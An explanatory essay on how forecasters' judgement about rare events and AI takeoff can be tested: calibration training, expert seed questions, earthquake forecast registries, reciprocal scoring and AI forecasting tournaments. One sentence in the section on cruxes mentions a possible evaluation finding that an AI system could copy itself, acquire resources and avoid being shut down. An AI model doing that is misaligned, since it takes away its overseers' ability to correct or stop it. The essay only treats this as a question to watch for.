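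In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten taught principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes (reference classes) was linked to significantly better scores. Reviewing past forecasts and considering other perspectives were linked to worse scores. Chang and colleagues suggest that people mostly reviewed forecasts that had gone badly. The result for comparison classes also needs caution, because forecasters chose when to use them and may have done so on questions with many precedents, which could have been easier. The principle closest to discontinuities, "wildcards, accidents, and black swans", had no significant link with accuracy.

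### Lower confidence or better judgement

A Brier score can improve because people become less overconfident or because they get better at telling what will happen. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) separated these two effects for 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions from the competition's first three years. They compared people's average confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

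| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. Nearly two thirds of that change came from lower confidence, and the share of correct forecasts rose by less than one percentage point. Every group still did poorly on extreme forecasts. When forecasters said they were certain, they were right 84% of the time.

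Lowering confidence improves calibration only for people who were overconfident. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and also judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course, and their calibration on this task improved by about one standard deviation after it. They had been underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident.

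The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally without making the analysts better at judging when they were right. The study had no control group, so practice or chance could explain some of the changes, but neither would easily explain why the analysts improved on one task and got worse on the other. The course materials also emphasized overconfidence and told trainees to assume that their first answer was wrong.

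If calibration training made people less confident in general, it would push their takeoff forecasts toward 50%. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 2% chance would raise the figure, and someone who gives it 95% would lower it. Their forecasts would move closer together even if one of them had been right.

Training also can't teach forecasters how a technology works. A course might persuade someone to widen the range around an estimate of Tadepalli's two returns, which determine whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, but it won't help them find out whether the returns are above 1. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were not noticeably more accurate. This is weak evidence that subject knowledge matters little, because self-rated expertise is a poor measure of knowledge. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good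 Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the project's researchers as saying that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of political knowledge.

### Weather forecasters and intelligence analysts

Weather forecasters, who get quick feedback on thousands of forecasts, are the standard example of a well-calibrated profession. Meteorologists in a study that Moore and colleagues cite had an average Brier score of 0.13 for next-day rain. The tournament forecasters came close, at 0.14, but only in the last week before each question closed. Experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors also get quick feedback and are well calibrated.

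Intelligence analysts receive little feedback, and it often comes late. An analysis of more than 2,000 of their forecasts found that the analysts were underconfident, especially when they were likely to be held accountable for mistakes. An earlier American study found slight overconfidence. The political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for many years also lacked quick, clear feedback, but they were persistently overconfident.

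Feedback probably explains only part of the difference in calibration between rain forecasters and analysts. Rain forecasters also answer nearly the same question every day and have good physical models, while analysts face a new question each time. Tournament forecasters received regular scores, yet those with two or three years of experience were about as well calibrated as those with one.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why feedback matters. Forecasters who learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast can always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of ten statements about the 2030s that will all come true if takeoff is slow and all prove false if it is fast. Either all ten will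 come true or none will, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated even if 70% was reasonable. Many forecasts about AI depend on one another in this way, so a long list of them may provide only a few independent tests.

### Practising on the history of technology

Forecasters could practice predicting discontinuities with data on old technologies. A trainer could take the cost series that Farmer and Lafond collected, or the trends from AI Impacts' study, and hide everything after a certain date. Trainees would forecast the next record, see the real figure and get a score. They could get feedback in an afternoon that would otherwise take decades.

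The score should depend on the size of each surprise, since missing a jump of 95 years is worse than missing one of 12. One approach is to ask trainees for a 90% range for how many years ahead of the old trend the next record will be. A standard scoring rule adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. Suppose one trainee gives a range from −2 to 5 years and another gives a range from −2 to 40.

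| Outcome | Score for −2 to 5 | Score for −2 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead of trend | 7 | 42 |
| 95 years ahead of trend | 7 + 20 × 90 = 1,807 | 42 + 20 × 55 = 1,142 |

If these are the only two outcomes, the wider range scores better on average only when the jump happens in more than 5% of cases. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps at about 1.4% of new data points, so a trainee would score better on average by ignoring them. Practice with 90% ranges would therefore teach people about ordinary errors and moderate surprises, but not about the rare jumps that matter most in this debate.

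The trainer would also have to ask for the probability of a jump of, say, 100 years or more. The logarithmic score suits such rare events better than the Brier score. But trainees would need a lot of practice, because at a rate of 1.4%, someone who forecast 50 data points would have about an even chance of seeing no large jumps, and 200 data points would contain about three on average.

No controlled trial of such a course seems to have been published. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts used a similar design but tested formulas instead of people. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) reports the nearest trial in a technical field, with 54 students and recent graduates of an Australian petroleum school. Participants gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. On general-knowledge questions, the share of the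 trained group's ranges that contained it rose from 42% before training to 59% after feedback. On petroleum engineering questions, the share was about 50%, no better than in the control group.

The training may have carried over slightly, since 50% is above the trained group's starting point. The study was too small to settle this, and the researchers had moved two people into the control group after they failed a quiz on the feedback. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve AI forecasts with general-knowledge quizzes.

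In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts of real future events in American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. Football provides many similar games and results every week, so forecasting it is much more like forecasting the weather than forecasting AI takeoff.

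### Why famous jumps spoil the exercise

Trainees already know what happens next in many of the hidden series. Anyone who sees a graph of the power of explosives that stops in 1944 can guess the next point without any skill at forecasting. Even someone who has never seen the price history of solar panels knows that they became cheap.

Removing the names, dates and units from the graphs would mostly prevent trainees from answering from memory, but it would also remove clues that could have made some jumps predictable, such as the speed of rockets before the first intercontinental missile. Trainees can use unlabelled graphs to learn how often trends break, but they need the labels to practise recognising a threshold. If the graphs are labelled, a good score may only show that trainees remember the history.

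Using obscure technologies would reduce the problem. The trainer could also ask people which series they recognised and leave those out of their scores. A safer test would use figures that don't exist yet, such as next year's battery prices, but trainees would have to wait for feedback and might never see a large jump.

### Whether quiet questions teach people to expect no change

Critics could object that the Good Judgment Project trained people for a world in which little changes. Its scenario course warned against predicting too much change. IARPA also avoided questions whose answers it judged less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so forecasters got little practice with events as improbable as a huge technological jump. Kokotajlo points out that the questions covered a few years at most, so they provide no direct evidence about the events AI Impacts studies. He still thinks the habits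 that worked are general enough to be worth copying.

One question shows how the problem could arise. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without such a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted under the question. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

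These scores are about what forecasters would get for saying 15% and 19% throughout. If nobody had died, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.05 and 0.07, and the trained teams would have done better. A single surprise therefore can't show that training made people too sceptical of change. Testing that would require checking, across many unlikely events, whether trained forecasters gave them lower probabilities than the rate at which they actually happened.

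A trainer could answer the objection by including many breaks in the practice set. But trainees also learn how often breaks occur there. If half the practice series contain a break, they may come to expect breaks everywhere, just as Kelly and Mandel's analysts seem to have learned to be less confident about everything.

The trainer can correct for this if they know the real frequency. Suppose half the practice series contain a jump, but only 2% of real ones do. A trainee who would say 60% in practice (odds of 1.5 to 1) should multiply those odds by 2/98, which gives about 3%. A practice forecast of 95% becomes about 28%. Trainees could then learn the warning signs from a set with many jumps and take the base rate from a sample not selected for jumps, such as Sempere's 50 technologies. For AI, this would work only if the same warning signs precede jumps as in older technologies.

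## Testing judgement about volcanoes, earthquakes and other rare events

Volcanologists, nuclear engineers and seismologists also have to give probabilities for events that few people have seen. They can't wait for enough eruptions, accidents or great earthquakes to score every forecaster, so they test judgement on related questions that can be answered sooner.

### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

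In 1988 Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed a way to test experts that became known as the classical model. Experts answer the client's questions, which nobody can yet settle. They also answer seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values and says the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of lying below them.

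The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Answers | Contribution to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 5% | 3 | 10.751 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 45% | 3 | −2.433 |
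| Between the 50% and 95% values | 45% | 2 | −3.244 |
| Above the 95% value | 5% | 2 | 5.545 |
| Total | 100% | 10 | 10.619 |

Each bin contributes twice the number of true values in it, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the observed share over the expected share. By a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom, an expert with accurate probabilities would get a total at least this high only about 1.4% of the time. This p-value, 0.014, is the calibration score, though it is approximate with so few questions. The expert scored badly because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have held 90% of them. An expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four bins would score 0.83.

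An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke's method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the plausible interval. If *p* is the probability in a bin and *r* is the bin's share of that interval, the informativeness score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the four bins. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 25, 50 and 75 scores 0.37.

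An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. If the badly calibrated expert above typically gave the narrower ranges and the well calibrated expert gave the wider ones, their products would be 0.016 and 0.30, and the well calibrated expert would get about 95% of the weight.

Calibration usually dominates because it varies far more than informativeness. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

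The Montserrat Volcano Observatory in the Caribbean has used the method for years. European and American nuclear regulators used it with 23 seed questions to estimate how material from a reactor accident would spread through the air. Other panels have assessed ice sheets, food poisoning and the chance that Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie.

### The dispute over performance weights

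The obvious alternative to performance weighting is to give every expert the same weight. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, but that is a weak test because the weights were fitted to the answers to those questions. The right test would use the questions the client asked, but their answers rarely become known.

Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

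Cooke objects that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the two experts deserve equal weight. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

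Colson and Cooke avoided most of this problem by setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and averaging the results over every way of choosing that 80%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Justin Eggstaff and his colleagues had earlier used every possible split and found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with a simpler way of combining the experts' medians, performance weighting improved point predictions by 58% and equal weighting by 29%.

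Cooke invented the method and has an interest in the result, but performance weights have now beaten equal weights in enough studies that the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Their combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-out questions. In a study of San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every split.

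Performance weights also scored better because they gave narrower ranges. On held-out questions they were about twice as informative as equal weights but only about three quarters as well calibrated. An engineer who needs a usable estimate may accept that trade-off. It is less suitable for forecasting AI takeoff, because a narrower distribution could leave out very fast takeoffs, which people most want to know about.

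### Seed questions for takeoff

A takeoff panel could give 5%, 50% and 95% values for quantities that will be known within six months, such as the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the longest time horizon METR has published and the computing power behind the largest training run. They would also estimate how many years takeoff will last, which Davidson measures from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. The organisers would combine these takeoff estimates, weighting each person's by their performance on the six-month questions, known as seed questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, but the cost would be small compared with what AI companies spend on evaluations.

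This version assumes that people who are good at judging their uncertainty about the next six months are also good at judging their uncertainty about takeoff. The cross-validation studies can't support that assumption, because they show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others.

The calibration test is also unreliable when AI questions depend on one another. If all ten true values always landed in the same bin, an expert with perfectly accurate ranges would fail whichever bin it was. The p-value would be about 0.001 for the bin between the 50% and 95% values, and less than one in a trillion for the bin above the 95% values. The organisers should therefore mix questions about different things, such as chip prices, staff numbers and differences between developers, and count closely related questions as one.

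### Registered forecasts of earthquakes

Unlike takeoff forecasters, seismologists can test their forecasts against many smaller events of the same kind. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability began in California in 2007. It grew out of a trial in which teams had to submit five-year forecasts before 1 January 2006. By 2018 its four centres were testing more than 400 models and model versions, according to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018).

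A typical model forecasts the number of earthquakes in each cell of a map, for each range of magnitudes, over a fixed period. Modellers and testers agree in advance on the region, the data source and the scoring, and nobody may reinterpret the observations afterwards. If a forecast changes over time, the modellers hand over their code and the testing centre runs it. Seismologists prefer testing forecasts this way to using hindcasts, which test models on past earthquakes, because a modeller who has already seen the earthquakes can unintentionally build their features into the model.

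The standard forecasts use a Poisson distribution for earthquake counts. A model with a mean of *λ* earthquakes assigns a probability of *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*ⁿ / *n*! to seeing *n*. Suppose one model has a mean of two earthquakes in a cell, another has a mean of five, and four occur. The first model gave this outcome a probability of 9.0% and the second gave it 17.5%, so the result favours the second by a factor of 1.9. One cell is weak evidence, but ten independent cells with the same result would favour the second model by a factor of nearly 800.

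The tests have changed the forecasting models seismologists use. In California, forecasts based on the locations of many small past earthquakes, down to magnitude 2, predicted moderate and strong earthquakes over five to ten years better than many models based on faults or ground deformation. The developers of California's official forecast then added the locations of small earthquakes to their next version. Newer models of ground shaking, though fitted to more data, did not always predict better than older ones, and seismologists might not have noticed this without a test.

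Seismologists can also extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones. In most regions, the number of earthquakes falls roughly tenfold for each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region with 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more should therefore have about one of magnitude 7 or more. Schorlemmer and colleagues list as an open question whether big earthquakes differ fundamentally from small ones. They expect that testing how large earthquakes behave in a single region could take decades or centuries, and recommend pooling data from the whole world. A model can fail much sooner if it rules out an earthquake that then occurs.

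Even counts of small earthquakes can be misleading, because earthquakes come in clusters and the Poisson formula assumes that they don't. Earthquakes triggered by the great Tohoku earthquake of 2011 dominated the record in Japan and made the one-year forecasts there meaningless.

### Whether small AI jumps could stand in for large ones

AI researchers could set up a similar registry. Modellers would submit code that forecasts how many AI systems released in the next two years will be at least three months, six months, a year or ten years ahead of trend. A testing centre would fix the benchmarks, the method of extending the trend and the date of each count. AI Impacts did not record jumps of less than ten years, so nobody has yet counted smaller jumps this way.

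The two invented forecasts below match for the smallest jumps. When the minimum size doubles, the number of jumps halves in one forecast and falls to a quarter in the other.

| Size of jump | Expected number, slow decline | Expected number, steep decline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months or more | 16 | 16 |
| 6 months or more | 8 | 4 |
| 1 year or more | 4 | 1 |
| 10 years or more | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Three jumps of a year or more would favour the slow decline by a factor of about three. The choice between the two forecasts matters because they differ fortyfold on jumps of ten years. The registry could therefore produce useful evidence within a few years, long before anyone saw a large jump.

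Using small jumps to estimate how often large ones happen is reliable only if both come from the same process. The history of technology gives some reason to doubt that they do. Counting small jumps in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, for example, would not have helped anyone predict the jump caused by the first non-stop flight, which had to wait until planes had enough range. The sizes of past jumps don't show whether the assumption holds. Among the events AI Impacts judged robust, 15 caused jumps of at least ten years, ten of at least a hundred and four of at least a thousand. If the count had kept falling by the same proportion as it did from 15 to ten, about seven jumps would have been of at least a thousand years, but with so few events, a count of four doesn't clearly contradict that pattern. The sample also probably favours large jumps, because most cases came from people's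 suggestions.

AI developers are also less independent of one another than the world's fault systems are. They copy one another's methods, so a single new idea could produce jumps at five companies, much as one earthquake sets off many aftershocks. The centre would have to count such a cluster as one event or use a formula that allows for clustering.

Counting jumps would also miss a smooth takeoff. Modellers who expect one should register forecasts of the pace of progress, such as the index points gained in each of the next eight quarters. They would have to assume that the early part of the curve is a reliable guide to progress once AI does nearly all the research.

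### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Some questions are about events that have no smaller version to count. For these, researchers have tried scoring forecasts against the judgement of other skilled forecasters in place of the missing outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

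People who expect the other team to look hard for the truth should do the same. But a team could also settle on an answer that takes no effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that careful work leads to the same number, the other two have to do it as well to win.

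Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, on topics like Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and also asked 17 superforecasters. The errors below are group medians, measured in standard deviations from the unrewarded group's average, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error across the whole range |
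|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for central estimates and slightly worse for the whole range. Both worked better than no reward. But the superforecasters were the most accurate group on central estimates, so people who tried to match them had an accurate target. The experiment shows that the incentive makes people try harder, but not what happens when the target group is wrong.

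A second study came closer to that problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly by the number of lives each would save in 2020 (rank correlation 0.83). Later research supported some of their judgements, such as the small effect they expected from banning large gatherings, but gave weaker support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

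Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two teams that read the same news and epidemiological models can agree closely and still share a large error.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalise someone who notices the error. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and their best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect the others to say. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance but expects the other team's median to be 1% should report (20 + 9 × 1)/10 = 2.9%. In a survey after the Covid study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact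 belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to suspect each other of bias. With large teams, both sides are also likely to find the same evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. These are good answers for economic or geopolitical questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for questions about human extinction, but allow that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

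Two panels could each estimate the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by Christiano's test of world output. Each member would predict the other panel's median and separately record a private belief. A large gap between private beliefs and reported forecasts would show that people were following the crowd. The method would still depend on the panels' errors mostly cancelling out, and whoever chose the members would strongly influence the result.

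### Searching for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, shows how much the choice of panel members could matter. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Under reciprocal scoring, a panel of sceptics would have rewarded answers near 0.12% and a panel of worried experts answers near 20%. On an evenly mixed panel, one extra member could move the median from one group's range to the other's.

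The two groups still disagreed after considerable effort. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates attributed this to new attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

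The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. For each candidate, they estimated the chance of a yes and what they would believe after a yes or a no. Those two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average to what the person believes now. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrations, a worried person whose forecast for 2100 is 25% sees a 20% chance that a reassuring event will happen. The forecast would drop to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

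One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the typical sceptic and worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities were expected to narrow it less, although people often argue about them. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the worried experts cared more about progress in making AI systems safe.

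The worried experts and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. So much of their disagreement seems to be about how quickly very capable AI would transform the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

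Such a study could ask about takeoff directly. Suppose the question is whether the best AI models will gain twice as many points on a fixed capability index in 2028 as in 2027, and two forecasters give these invented answers:

| | Chance of fast takeoff now | Chance of a yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast takeoff | 40% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Doubts it | 5% | 10% | 23% | 3% |
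| Gap | 35 points | | 27 points | 22 points |

Either answer would bring them closer together, because they disagree strongly about what will happen in 2028. If they both thought a yes equally likely, the gap between them after the answer would still average 35 points, unless one answer made them swap sides. The organisers therefore need a question on which the two camps' forecasts differ. But in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could close a large gap, people would probably already disagree less.

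This approach assumes that people will react to evidence as they predict, but they may not. For both groups in the study, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, which could mean that people trust their peers' reasoning or that they simply follow their group. Forecasters in a takeoff study should publish the whole row of numbers in advance, so that anyone can compare their predicted change of mind with the real one in January 2029. Rosenberg and colleagues' study leaves open whether someone who was right about 2028 should also be trusted about takeoff.

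## Tournaments and panels that forecast AI progress

Nobody can score a takeoff forecast yet, but groups of forecasters have made many dated predictions about smaller steps in AI, and some have resolved. Most older predictions were too vague to score. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

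### Steinhardt's contests and the early Metaculus record

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On MATH, a set of math contest problems, they expected 12.7% in 2022, but the actual best score was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that a single model, Minerva, had raised the record from 7% to 50%.

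That was a jump in one score, but AI Impacts probably wouldn't count it as a discontinuity. Under the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues used, going from 7% to 50% takes 2.6 units of capability if the benchmark's slope is 1, and 0.9 units if it is 3. At their rate of 0.55 units a year, that is between about one and a half and five years of progress, well below the ten years AI Impacts requires. Minerva was also given extra training on mathematical text, so its score overstates its general ability.

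Forecasts made after that miss were better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022. A year later, the record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the record on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, had done slightly better than he had. The MATH score was within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU score was far outside their range for that benchmark.

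A larger set of questions gave a less one-sided result. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved. Over all 69, outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should if forecasts are unbiased. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the measures other than benchmarks had little to do with AI progress. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the paper counts may have depended on conference deadlines.

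### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that occurred.

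| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters had some warning. One participant cited Steinhardt's first contest as a reason not to underestimate future progress. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had not yet heard of Minerva. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

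The logarithmic score shows how far apart the groups were on the Olympiad. The superforecasters' penalty was −log₂(0.023) = 5.4 bits and the experts' was −log₂(0.086) = 3.5 bits, where each bit represents one halving of the probability. The experts' penalty was 1.9 bits smaller because they had given the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability. Both groups did very poorly on the Brier score, with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts.

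Adding up all four results gives a gap of 6 bits, or a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they all resulted from better language models.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate over the 38 questions, so the experts' advantage did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

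Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

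The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts were further off on both, forecasting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. Superforecasters therefore didn't expect too little change in every field. In these examples, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

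### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the same institute began surveying a panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 339 experts, who were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

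The first survey asked experts to forecast the best AI score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The record in April 2025 was 19%. The experts' median forecast was 31%, and the actual score was about 41%. This was an ordinary miss, because the typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, which puts the outcome just inside the middle half of the forecast.

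The forecasts for later years did much worse. Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that AI had reached 94% by September. The typical expert had given AI only a 25% chance of exceeding 93% by the end of 2030.

Whether AI jumped ahead of its trend is a separate question, and percentage points are a poor scale for answering it. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, steady growth in capability produces a straight line in log odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the score. Murphy and colleagues put the record score at 1.03% in June 2024. From then until April 2025, the odds of solving a problem rose roughly 22-fold, from about 0.010 to 0.235. The fourth column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by extending that growth.

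| Date | Experts' median | Public's median | Straight line in log odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 77% | 41% |
| September 2026 | | | 98% | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | Over 99% | |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | Over 99% | |

The line is crude because it uses only two points, and the first represents a handful of solved problems. It was much too high for the end of 2025, since the odds grew only threefold between April and December 2025, then about 23-fold by September 2026. Still, the score that astonished the panel was slightly below the line, which anyone could have drawn when the panel made its forecasts. Todd similarly attributes his own low forecasts to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

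In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that an AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

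These forecasts match the slower of METR's two trends. About 8.4 months remained in the year when the survey opened. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024, 1.5 hours grows to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours. If it doubles every four months, as it did later, it grows to about 6.4 hours. Todd, who also sits on the panel, predicted six hours. The calculation assumes that METR's trends apply equally to the 80% time horizon.

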